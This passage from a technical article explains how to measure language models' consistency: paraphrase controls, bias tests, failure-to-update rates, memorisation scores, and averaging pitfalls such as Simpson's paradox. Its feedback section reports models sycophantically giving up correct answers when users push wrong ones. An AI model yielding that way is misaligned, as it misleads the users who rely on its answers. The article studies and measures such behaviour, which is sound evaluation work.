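It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 scores about 0.021 but does not add to a flip rate.

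In simulations with a known effect size, this measure reliably detected moderate shifts, while tests based on flip rates detected them at a rate barely above that of false alarms. The difference was greatest when the model almost always gave the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases when asked whether a patient needed resources such as laboratory tests or a referral, so few edits could change its answer.

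These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and they are not meaningful for long written answers. A tester can instead run each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, but this costs more and adds sampling error.

### What remained after the comparison

Yang and colleagues used their method to re-examine *MedPerturb*, a 2025 study that reported that changes to patients' gender and writing style influenced models more than human experts. The re-analysis used 100 medical cases and three yes-or-no questions about care. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests.

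Only five tests were significant after a correction for the number of tests, all involving colourful language and the 8-billion-parameter model. On the question about managing at home, the colourful-language edit changed a share of answers 17 percentage points higher than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The count of 5 in 120 overstates the amount of evidence because the five measures all describe the same cases. 100 cases may also be too few to detect small effects. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the edits' effects harder to distinguish from those of paraphrasing. But GPT-5.2 often changed too little text to match the two style edits. Those smaller paraphrases should have made the edits look more influential, so they cannot explain why the tests of uncertain language found nothing.

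The method did find bias in another experiment. Yang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the models' odds of "professor" by about 40%, and changing a woman's to a man's raised them correspondingly. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that the swap rarely changed the answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's flip rate was no longer significant, but the effect on its probabilities was.

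This bias was clearest in the tests that measured the direction of the change. The other tests measured only its size, which can conceal a consistent bias. For example, if changing a person's race raises the probability of approval by 5 points in every case, while paraphrasing raises it by 5 points in half the cases and lowers it by 5 in the rest, the average size of the change is the same, but only the change of race favours one group.

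Their re-analysis of *DiscrimEval*, a test of discrimination in decisions such as approving an application, found that changing a person's group did not move the probabilities significantly more than a paraphrase did in any of the 14 comparisons between groups. But the tests ignored the direction of the changes, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 2.7 on average. The results therefore leave open whether the model consistently favoured one group.

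### Choosing a control

The right control depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Measurement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model unstable at all? | Disagreement between runs of one prompt | None |
| Is it unstable to wording? | Disagreement between the source question and a rewording | Repeats of the same prompts |
| Is it unstable to this particular change? | Disagreement between the source question and the edited version | A paraphrase of matched size |

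The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Yang and colleagues also compared the *MedPerturb* edits with repeated runs of the original prompts, for 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 combinations, the edit had an effect beyond chance variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed that of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistical tests, and the paraphrase test was harder to pass, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.

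If the defect being measured is sensitivity to wording, subtracting the effect of a paraphrase removes the defect from the measurement. Suppose a model changes 3% of its answers when a tester repeats the question, 18% when the tester paraphrases it and 20% when the tester contraposes a premise. Contraposition adds only 2 points to the effect of a paraphrase, but rewording of some kind accounts for 17 points beyond random variation. Reporting a defect rate of 2% would make the model look reliable, and a model that changed 40% of its answers under both edits would have a reported rate of zero.

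A model's answer can change even when the same question is repeated, so hidden defect rates for equivalent variants need to be compared with the rate of change on repeats. Liu and colleagues made this comparison and found that answers changed about 20 percentage points more often on their logical rewrites than on repeats. This is good evidence of sensitivity to the form of a question. To show that a particular law of logic causes the changes, a tester would also need a paraphrase that does not use that law.

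In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' output. They gave these judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, and measured each judge's agreement with itself. When the judges rated the coherence of a summary, agreement was 18.1 percentage points lower across the two wordings than on repeats of the same prompt. The difference was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

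Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement on identical prompts can be misleading when a model is very noisy. On the summaries, Claude Haiku's ratings agreed 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% across wordings, a loss of 20.6 points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement fell from 67.0% to 61.6%, a loss of 5.4 points. A user who rewords the instruction will see DeepSeek's rating change almost twice as often as Haiku's, even though its smaller loss makes it appear less sensitive to wording.

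The formula for disagreement explains why. Let $q_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ on the reworded prompt. The two wordings get different answers with probability $1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$. Subtracting the average of the two prompts' own repeat rates leaves

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

This result is zero only if the rewording leaves every probability unchanged. It is 81 percentage points if the rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 5%, but only 16 points if the probability falls from 70% to 30%, although the usual answer reverses in both cases. The tester should repeat both prompts, because repeating only the source can give a negative result when the model is more certain about the variant.

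Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude a judge's results from the main comparison when it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on identical prompts. This removes the most misleading differences, but also the least stable judges. Including these judges lowers the average loss on the summaries from 18.1 to 15.8 points, even though they change their ratings more often. Publishing the repeat rate next to the violation rate shows how often a model's answers change and how much the rewording adds to that.

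## Experiments in which the right answer changes

A model that answers True to every question has a violation rate and a hidden defect rate of 0% on equivalent variants. If the conclusion of the Tweety argument becomes "Tweety cannot fly", the right answer changes from True to False, but the model still answers True. It repeats its old answer on every variant that changes the right answer to a question it got right.

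A model that reversed its answer after any edit would have the opposite fault. For yes-or-no questions that a model first answered correctly, four simple policies give these results:

| Policy | Still right on equivalent variants | Right on changed variants |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer True | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the answer after any edit | 0% | 100% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Reason correctly | 100% | 100% |

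Either column alone gives a perfect score to a model that does no reasoning.

### Counting old answers separately

The *failure-to-update rate* is the share of correctly answered source questions for which the model repeats its old answer on a changed variant. Suppose a model has answered 50 source questions correctly, and the tester gives it one changed variant of each:

| Answer to the changed variant | Number | Share |
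|---|---|---|
| The new right answer | 35 | 70% |
| The old answer | 10 | 20% |
| Another wrong answer | 5 | 10% |

The failure-to-update rate is 20%, and the error rate on the changed variants is 30%. A model that gives the old answer may have missed the edit or recalled the original question, while any other wrong answer more likely comes from a reasoning error made after taking the edit into account.

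This distinction depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer to a changed variant is the old answer, so the two rates are equal. With $m$ options, a model that guesses at random repeats the old answer $1/m$ of the time, and $1/(m-1)$ of its errors are old answers. With three labels, those shares are a third and a half. When the answer is a number the model has to work out, a chance match is much less likely, so an old answer is stronger evidence that the model failed to update.

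### Other names and other denominators

The name "failure-to-update rate" is not standard. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud software, uses "failure to update belief" to describe a model keeping a claim after later evidence contradicts it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) measures "outdated-content retention", which was lowest (3.0%) when new medical guidance added something and highest (10.7%) when it changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation.

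Three other measures are closer but use different denominators. Thatikonda and colleagues report "original-answer retention" on edited logic problems. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts "old-value" answers about facts that a later statement has replaced. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports a "correct update rate" for models that receive a correction, and one minus that rate is the failure rate.

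| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-update rate | Old answers | Changed variants of correctly answered source questions |
| Original-answer retention | The benchmark's original answer | All edits that change the answer |
| Old-value rate | Replaced values | All valid responses |
| Old-value share of errors | Replaced values | Wrong responses |
| One minus the correct update rate | Answers that are still wrong | Questions the model first answered wrongly |

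In the example with 50 variants, the same answers that give a failure-to-update rate of 20% would give an old-value share of errors of 67% (10 out of 15). One minus the correct update rate differs most from the others because it starts from wrong answers instead of right ones and includes models that switch from one wrong answer to another.

The abbreviation FUR can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues use it for "False Unreported Rate", their name for the consistent-error rate on equivalent variants, which all have the same right answer.

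### Changed mathematics problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, altering as little text as possible. The original method still solves the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a different, more difficult method. Each variant has a new answer, which a second annotator checked.

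In one source problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer becomes 1/36 because the second person must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

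Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The last two columns below count hard variants on which a model gave the original problem's answer.

| Model | Source | Simple | Hard | Old answers among hard errors | Old answers among all 279 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 (15.0%) | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 (16.4%) | 3.6% |
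| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 (8.3%) | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 (7.6%) | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 (7.2%) | 6.5% |

Old answers make up about twice as large a share of o1-mini's errors as of GPT-4o's, because o1-mini makes so few other errors. O1-mini still gives old answers on a smaller share of all problems. The counts also limit how high the failure-to-update rate can be. O1-mini solved 263 source problems, so its rate is at most 9 in 263, or 3.4%. The rate is at most 7.5% for GPT-4o and 17.6% for Llama.

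Repeated answers therefore explain only a small part of the drop on the hard variants. The annotators made those problems harder on purpose, so much of the drop would occur even if the models had never seen the originals.

A model can also carry over part of the original problem without repeating its answer. In one source problem, the task is to find all integers that satisfy an equation, and in the hard variant it is to find only the smallest. On the variant, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as its answer. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this broader kind of carry-over. Those estimates are based on few cases and on the readers' judgement.

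A model may have memorised answers even if it rarely repeats them when the problems change. MetaMath 13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the source problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set, which strongly suggests memorisation. On simple variants of the training problems, its accuracy fell to 7.3%, from 53 right answers to 12. Yet it gave the old answer on only 13 of the 279 simple variants.

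Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before the hard variant. O1-mini's accuracy stayed at 78.5%, but 24 answers went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the counts were 57 and 27. Chance probably caused some of these changes, since o1-mini solved the smallest-integer problem in only 15 of 20 repeated runs.

The project's leaderboard later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in early 2025. Newer models have little room to improve on the source questions. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a ranking on 500 problems from the same benchmark, with 96.4% in January 2026.

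### Edited logic problems

Besides edits that keep the answer, Thatikonda and colleagues made single edits that change it, for example by replacing "or" with "and", deleting a "not", or reversing "to the left of" in a puzzle about the order of objects. A solver calculated the new answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the sentence to match. They tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and published these results in August 2026. Five of the models are:

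| Model | Retention, FOLIO | Retention, ordering puzzles | FOLIO accuracy after edits that keep the answer | FOLIO accuracy after edits that change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 15.9% | 3.4% | −0.1 points | −22.7 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 23.2% | 18.9% | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.5% | 13.1% | +3.6 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 36.2% | 24.0% | −5.6 | −27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 16.0% | +5.3 | −21.3 |

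Accuracy on FOLIO fell far more when an edit changed the right answer than when it preserved it. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on patterns they associate with the original questions. However, the two sets of edits may differ in difficulty, because an edit that changes the answer has to affect a premise the argument needs, while an edit that preserves it need not.

Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell by almost as much as Gemma 3 27B's, but Qwen3 4B gave the original answer much less often. Thatikonda and colleagues therefore attribute its drop to difficulty with the reasoning rather than to retention. They could not have distinguished the two from accuracy alone.

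The test was whether each model's retention rate was above 10%. That threshold is low for FOLIO, where a model guessing among three labels would return the original answer about 33% of the time. The FOLIO percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 69 edits. Llama's 42.0% is 29 of 69, while guessing would give about 23, and a difference of six could easily be chance. The lower rates on the ordering puzzles may partly reflect a larger number of answer options.

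### A memorisation score with the same formula

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Bob must be the knight and Ann the knave. Xie and colleagues' software makes edits like this by replacing a statement or part of one, and it ensures that the solution changes.

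Their memorisation score, LiMem, multiplies accuracy by one minus the *consistency ratio*, which is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. With one variant per puzzle, the model solves both versions of $K$ puzzles and only the original version of $L$, out of $N$ in total, so

$$\text{LiMem} = \frac{K+L}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{K+L}\right) = \frac{L}{N}.$$

This is the formula for the hidden defect rate, applied to changed variants. It differs from the failure-to-update rate because $L$ includes every wrong answer and $N$ includes source puzzles the model failed to solve. If the 50 right source answers in the earlier example came from 60 questions, LiMem would be 15 out of 60, or 25%, while the failure-to-update rate would still be 20%.

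A model can have a high LiMem without memorising anything. If it had a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, independently for each version, it would score $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ on puzzles it had never seen. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence of memorisation by comparing puzzles inside and outside a model's training data. After further training on the puzzles, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini generally scored higher on those they had trained on, with LiMem at about 50% for puzzles with eight people. Their accuracy on new puzzles also improved, so the models had learned something about solving puzzles as well as memorising many of them.

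One of the study's edits swaps the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, which reverses every label in the solution. Most of the other edits only reword the puzzle. The trained models got almost none of the role-swapped puzzles right, as would happen if they kept the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave". Llama's LiMem was about 80%.

### Facts that later statements replace

In the experiments on mathematics and logic problems, the model normally answers the changed variant without seeing the source question, whereas in a long conversation the old answer is still in the text. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a user says that a visual learning style works best, then later says "I actually prefer reading". When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5 7B answered "visual".

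A simpler test assigned new values to the same variable several times among unrelated lines. Qwen made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of that variable. It was almost perfect on equally long texts that never replaced the value, so length alone did not cause the errors.

Other models fail differently. Guo and colleagues ran 144 trials each on Pythia-160M, a very small research model, and Gemma-2B:

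| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 15 | 68 |
| Old value | 129 | 14 |
| Other answer | 0 | 62 |
| Error rate | 89.6% | 52.8% |
| Old-value rate | 89.6% | 9.7% |
| Old-value share of errors | 100% | 18.4% |

Gemma answered wrongly in more than half the trials but returned an old value in fewer than one in ten. It was also unreliable when nothing had replaced the original value, so most of its errors are weak evidence of how well it handles updated values.

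Moving an old value closer to the question can make a model more likely to return it, even when the text marks the value as obsolete. Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of this kind from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before it, keeping the set of messages the same. The share of questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered with an old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never returned an old value in either position, although it answered 1.7% and 3.5% of the questions wrongly, respectively.

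The answer format also affects which errors a model makes. On a separate test of changing preferences, Qwen scored 69.3% when it wrote its own answers and 70.9% when it chose from options. Old values made up 82.1% of its errors on written answers and 29.4% on multiple choice. Another model labelled many of the written answers, so the 82.1% is uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

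A model that answers with an old value can still represent the current one internally. Guo and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the current value. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With shuffled labels, this fell to between 3% and 6%. They then shifted a smaller Qwen model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the text) towards the current value, and accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.2%. Because a separate program must first find the current value, the method is more useful for locating the failure than as a general repair.

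Giving a model more text can make it return outdated answers more often. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a system that looks up stored statements before answering. On 63 questions with conflicting old and new facts, retrieving about 33 statements instead of 4 reduced the right answers from 35 to 22 and raised the old answers from 27 to 41. Some of these old answers are hardly wrong. For example, "rugby union" counted as obsolete because the new answer was "rugby".

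Newer models handle simple replacements much better. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could reason at greater length, answered all 36 correctly.

Models have more trouble when each change depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked which item was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Of Opus's other 22 responses, 13 named an item that had been in the slot earlier, and 9 reached the length limit without an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given only the final contents of the slots.

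Those 13 answers are weak evidence that Opus preferred old information. After so many moves, almost every item has been in almost every slot, so nearly any wrong item counts as an old value. In one case, Opus followed an item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then misread a swap and ended up with the wrong item. The scoring treats this slip the same as a failure to update.

### Changing an answer after feedback

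A user may reply to an answer with a correction, an objection or new evidence. The question and its right answer stay the same, but the model has to decide whether the user's reply justifies changing its answer. Giving way without a good reason is a form of *sycophancy*.

Nee and colleagues used a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions with four options. When a model's first answer was right, the tester suggested a wrong option. When it was wrong, the tester suggested the right one. They define two rates:

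- $F$ is the share of right answers that the model abandons after a wrong suggestion.
- $U$ is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a right suggestion.

Their *selectivity* score is

$$S = U - F.$$

Six of their ten models show how much the score can conceal:

| Model | First answer right | $F$ | $U$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
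| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3 adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its selectivity was zero. A model that ignored every suggestion would get the same score. A test that used only correct suggestions would make SmolLM3 look like a perfect learner. Gemma's negative score means that it abandoned right answers after wrong suggestions more often than it corrected wrong answers after right suggestions.

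Gemini and Haiku have similar selectivity but very different behaviour. Suppose two models start with 80% accuracy, one with Gemini's values of $F$ and $U$ and the other with Haiku's. If a user always suggests the opposite of what the model has, a wrong option for a right answer and the right option for a wrong one, final accuracy is

$$0.8(1-F) + 0.2U,$$

or 88% with Gemini's values and 62% with Haiku's. If the user suggests only right answers and never disturbs a right one, the figures are about 92% and almost 100%. Which policy is better depends on how often users are right, so a reader needs both $F$ and $U$.

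These suggestions contain no evidence, so a model can tell a right one from a wrong one only by using what it already knows. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish responses to pressure without evidence from responses to evidence. They define *unsupported yielding* as giving up a right answer when the user proposes a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?", and *rational updating* as correcting a wrong answer after reading a note that supports the right one. Across four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B yielded in an average of 70.5% of the relevant cases and updated in 60.7%, while Qwen3 8B yielded in 17.1% and updated in 53.7%.

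The team then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded accepting evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates changed as follows on EX-FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects:

| Training | Dataset | Yielding to pressure | Updating on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
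| Resist pressure | EX-FEVER | −32.9 points | −53.7 points |
| Resist pressure | PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Both kinds of example | EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Both kinds of example | PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure also made it ignore good evidence. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement. On PopQA, however, the same training improved both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to good evidence, and adding examples of justified updating to the training removed almost all of the harm on EX-FEVER. The harm is therefore a real but avoidable risk of training against sycophancy.

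Ma and colleagues count a trade-off for Llama on three of the four datasets after the training to resist pressure. One is TruthfulQA, where updating rose by 0.1 points when the evidence came as a reference note and fell by 3.0 when the user presented it as a personal claim. This small change counts the same as the collapse on EX-FEVER. After training on both kinds of example, they count a trade-off on only one dataset for Llama, but still on three for Qwen3 8B, which had yielded least to begin with. They also found that yielding and updating rely on many of the same internal components, which may explain why training one often affects the other.

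### Contrast sets and joint scores

A *contrast set* is a group of slightly edited questions. Johnson and Marasović give an example that starts with whether Marsilea or Brabejum, two plant genera, has more species, then changes "more" to "fewer". The answer changes from Marsilea to Brabejum. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" might answer the first question correctly, but a model needs to understand the comparison to get both right.

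The *joint score* is the share of sets in which the model answers every question correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on any set whose right answers differ. One model that Johnson and Marasović re-examined judges whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. It answered 88.0% of questions correctly and got both questions right in 78.8% of pairs. Joint scores depend on accuracy, so they need the same comparison with chance as other consistency scores.

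A test that pairs each source question with one changed variant still misses models that are easily confused by rewording. Adding an equivalent variant to each pair covers both this fault and the failure to notice a change. In the invented test of 100 groups, the model got both the source question and its equivalent variant right in 62. Suppose it also gets a changed variant right in 50 of those 62. Its joint score is then 50%, compared with a static accuracy of 80%. In the other 12 groups, the model may have ignored the change, or noticed it and reasoned badly. The joint score doesn't distinguish between these, so the tester still has to count separately how often the model gives the source question's answer to the changed variant.

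Training on whole contrast sets can improve joint scores. In work by Dua and colleagues (2021) that Johnson and Marasović re-analysed, training a model to compare the questions in each set raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and its joint score from 52.1% to 64.7%.

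## How averaging across models and categories misleads

A model's overall violation rate is an average over every kind of variant in the test. If $v_c$ is the violation rate in category $c$ and $w_c$ is that category's share of the test groups, the overall rate is

$$\sum_c w_c v_c.$$

The test's design determines the weights $w_c$, and changing them can change which model looks more consistent. Zhou and colleagues published enough detail on their logic-based variants to show how this happens with real models.

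### The weights behind an overall rate

The first column of the table gives the rounded published violation rates over all test groups combined. The other two columns are recalculated from the published rates for each category and each relation.

| Model | All groups pooled | Four categories weighted equally | 19 relations weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
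| o4-mini | 22.1% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 27.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 31.6% | 28.5% |

When the four categories count equally, o4-mini moves ahead of Claude by 0.08 percentage points. Claude did better on changes to formulas and premises, and o4-mini did better on changes to symbols and conclusions. Formulas and premises make up 68% of the test groups but only half of the equally weighted average. The two models would tie if those two categories made up about 51% of the test.

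In the 68% figure, a category's weight depends mainly on how many relations it contains, because Zhou and colleagues capped each relation at 200 groups. Premises have 1,000 groups across five relations, while symbols have 400 across two. These weights don't reflect how often users reword questions in these ways. If Zhou and colleagues had divided symbol renaming into five relations instead of two, it would have counted for much more, and Claude's lead would have shrunk or disappeared.

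Neither ranking is reliable. If the groups were independent and the two models' results were unrelated, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be about 2 points, which is larger than Claude's 1.2-point lead.

No set of weights suits every purpose. A company choosing a model could weight each category of rewording by how often its own users produce it. Someone comparing models in general has no such frequencies, and needs the rate for each category to see whether the ranking depends on the weights. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest violation rate in all four categories, so it ranks last under any weights.

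### What an average over models hides

Adding "or" and a false statement to the conclusion was the relation with the highest average violation rate, but it was the most disruptive relation for only two of the six models, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner. A developer who used the average to decide what to fix would pick the wrong relation for the other four.

Averaging by model type can hide even more. On the same relation, the two reasoning models had the lowest and highest defect rates of the six, with o4-mini at 23.5% and DeepSeek Reasoner at 53%. Their average, 38.3%, is close to the other four models' average of 37.1%, so comparing only the averages would suggest that reasoning models behave much like the rest.

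Violation rates also differ within a category. Among the five formula relations with 200 groups each, the average violation rates ranged from 15.6% for reordering "for all" or "there is" to 32.3% for rewriting negations. Two studies could report very different rates for "formula changes" because they used different laws of logic.

Ordinary accuracy scores have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with each question labelled by subject and skill, and uses it to compare 15 open models. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy on the English questions differed by at most 5 points, the median difference was 1.24 points. Averaging the sizes of each pair's differences across subjects, so that a lead in one subject does not offset a deficit in another, gives a median of 4.70 points.

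Chance differences also raise that second figure, since they count as positive whatever their direction. But the English set had 32,954 questions in six broad subjects, so chance probably explains little of the gap. The models' ranking changed between subjects. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that was better at science was worse at art and sports.

An average can hide a change over time as well as a difference between models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run with seven categories of behaviour, two shifted clearly while the overall score did not move. Choosing those two after seeing the results could have exaggerated the effect, because chance alone makes some categories look worse than others. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for both and reported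 only the results from those.

### The choice of denominator

Llama 3.3 has a slightly lower hidden defect rate than o4-mini but a higher conditional rate. The published percentages correspond to these counts, out of 3,091 test groups:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right source answers | 2,021 | 2,144 |
| Right answers lost on the variant | 402 | 407 |
| Hidden defect rate | 13.0% | 13.2% |
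| Conditional hidden defect rate | 19.9% | 19.0% |

Llama lost five fewer answers, but from a total that was 123 smaller. Both differences are too small to show which model is better, so the example only illustrates how a ranking can depend on the denominator.

A researcher can combine conditional rates from several models by averaging the rates or by pooling the counts. In the SimpleQA results from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 45 of 398 right answers (11.3%) and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2 of 5 (40%). Averaging the two rates gives 25.7%, while pooling the counts gives 47 of 403, or 11.7%. The average gives Qwen's five answers the same weight as GPT-4.1's 398, and the pooled rate almost entirely reflects GPT-4.1. For Zhou and colleagues' six models, both methods give 20.1%, because the models had similar numbers of right answers.

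### Simpson's paradox

The conditional rate can even favour a model that is worse on every kind of question. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard source questions, with one equivalent variant of each. These invented results show how many right answers each model lost on the variants:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 5 of 100 (5%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Hard questions | 18 of 60 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
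| All questions | 23 of 160 (14.4%) | 12 of 110 (10.9%) |

Model B has a higher defect rate than model A on both easy and hard questions, but a lower rate overall. Each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly. Hard questions make up 38% of A's right answers but only 9% of B's, and both models have much higher defect rates on hard questions. A's overall rate is higher because A could answer more of the hard questions.

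*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes Simpson's paradox as a method being better in every case but worse overall. It attributes the paradox to the difference between averaging a measure over cases and computing it once from the pooled data.

The unconditional hidden defect rate does not help, since it is higher for A (11.5%) than for B (6%). Consistent accuracy puts A ahead, with both answers right in 68.5% of groups against 49% for B. But it combines the ability to answer the source questions with the ability to keep those answers on equivalent questions, and a tester may want to measure only the second.

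One remedy is to give both models the same mix of questions. If $h_c$ is a model's conditional rate in category $c$, its *standardised rate* is

$$\sum_c w_c h_c,$$

with the same weights $w_c$ for every model. If easy and hard questions count equally, A's rate is 17.5% and B's is 24%. Using A's own mix for both gives 14.4% and 20%, and using B's gives 7.3% and 10.9%. The figures depend on the mix, but A comes out ahead with any of them, because a model with a lower rate in every category must have a lower average when the weights are the same.

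The remedy works only for the categories the tester has defined. If B's ten hard questions were easier than most of A's 60, the rates of 30% and 40% would still not be comparable.

The other remedy is to keep only the source questions that both models answered correctly, as Thomas and Thomas did with their restated theorems. If A answered all ten of B's hard questions correctly, the shared set has 110 questions, and B's rate on them is still 10.9%. If A lost three of the ten hard answers, its rate would be 8 of 110, or 7.3%. This controls for difficulty without labeling questions as easy or hard.

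But 50 of A's hard questions then drop out, leaving mostly easy ones. The shared set also shrinks with each model added. If Zhou and colleagues' six models got questions right independently of one another, all six would get the source question right in only 12% of the test groups. The real share is probably higher, because models tend to get the same questions right, but it cannot exceed Llama's static accuracy of 65%.

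Zhou and colleagues tested every model on essentially the same groups, so comparing two models' violation rates by category cannot produce Simpson's paradox. Comparing their conditional rates could, but Zhou and colleagues do not publish those by category, so readers can't check.

### Splits chosen after the fact

Dividing the results into categories is not always safer than pooling them. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) looks for a way to split the data so that every part reverses the overall comparison. It mentions litigation as a possible use, where someone could find the split that most strongly reverses the conclusion and then think of a description for the parts.

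Suppose model C loses 10 of 100 right answers and model D loses 20 of 100. Someone who wants D to look better could search for a property of the questions that divides them like this:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| With the property | 9 of 18 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Without it | 1 of 82 (1.2%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| All | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

C now looks worse on both kinds of question. The trick depends on the two models answering different questions correctly, so that the property can divide each model's questions in different proportions. If both models are compared on the same questions, any split gives them the same mix, and no split can reverse the result in every part. A tester can also prevent the trick by fixing the categories before seeing any answers.

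### When a gain in one part covers a loss in another

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) give an example that they link to Simpson's paradox. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to give less gender-biased answers, then tested them for other biases, such as those about age or physical appearance. Half the questions gave enough information to answer. The other half were ambiguous, and their right answer was always an option such as "Not answerable".

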